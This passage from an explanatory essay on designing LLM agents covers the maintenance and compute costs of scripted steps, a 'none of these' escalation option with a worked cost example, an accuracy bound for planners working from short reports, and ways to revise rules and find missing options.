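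The rules then need maintenance. When an airline changes its refund policy, a script based on the old policy may be wrong. Salesforce warns that an agent with too much fixed logic becomes expensive to maintain and can't handle the variety of real conversations. It recommends leaving more to the model while a company's procedures are still changing. The open-ended ScienceWorld experiments are an extreme case.

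How much computation the structure adds or saves depends on what it replaces. On the puzzles with fixed positions, Qwen took 3.6 seconds and about 260 tokens for a direct answer, 11.3 seconds and about 700 tokens for a translation, and 16.5 seconds and about 620 tokens for five votes. The solver needed only about 0.003 seconds, so nearly all the translation time went into writing the formal description. Reusing a description saves most of that time.

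Amonkar and colleagues found that larger models usually used fewer reasoning tokens to formalise a problem than to solve it directly. Salesforce says its old system needed at least three model calls for even a simple request, and that scripted steps need none. Reductions like these are a good reason to script routine steps, even if the model would get them right.

### Ways out of a wrong structure

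Defenders of hard structure can reply that a system doesn't have to trust its own list of options. The simplest remedy is to include a "none of these" option and send those cases to a person. Suppose the right answer is missing from the list in 50 of 1,000 tasks. The model chooses "none of these" in 40 of those cases and, by mistake, in 19 of the other 950. A person then reviews 59 cases, and wrong answers due to missing options fall from 50 to 10. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer costs more than about one and a half times as much as a person's time on one case.

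When the model chooses "none of these", the system should hand the case to a person or stop without acting, so that the rules remain binding. If the model could instead do whatever it thought best, every rule in the structure would become optional. Customers will sometimes have to wait, which is a real drawback for a company that bought an agent to avoid queues.

A model may also fail to notice that an option is missing, because the program has told it too little. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, prove a limit for planners that work from short reports. Suppose two people must work in the same time slot, and the reports narrow this down to h equally likely slots. The planner can look up one slot at a time in the original records. After q lookups it has tested at most q slots, and its final answer can name one more, so its chance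 of being right is at most

(q + 1) / h

With ten slots and three lookups, the limit is 40%. More reasoning can bring a planner up to this limit, but to do better it needs a more useful report or more access to the records.

If a design gives each model call only the information it supposedly needs, somebody has to decide what that is, and they may get it wrong. The model should therefore be able to request more. Looking something up is usually harmless, so a program can allow it freely while still restricting what the model may change.

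The third remedy is to revise the rules after failures. This works best for missing rules, because the bad answers they let through tend to attract complaints. But a team that only hears about bad answers will keep adding rules and may never learn which ones are false. To find false rules, somebody also has to review rejected answers.

Missing options need a different test. A company could let an unrestricted model propose answers to a sample of old cases, without acting on them, and have people compare these with the restricted system's answers. If people often prefer a proposal that the structure doesn't allow, they can add the option or record why it is excluded. In the trip example, this test might uncover the half-price ticket, if the model can search beyond the database that left it out.
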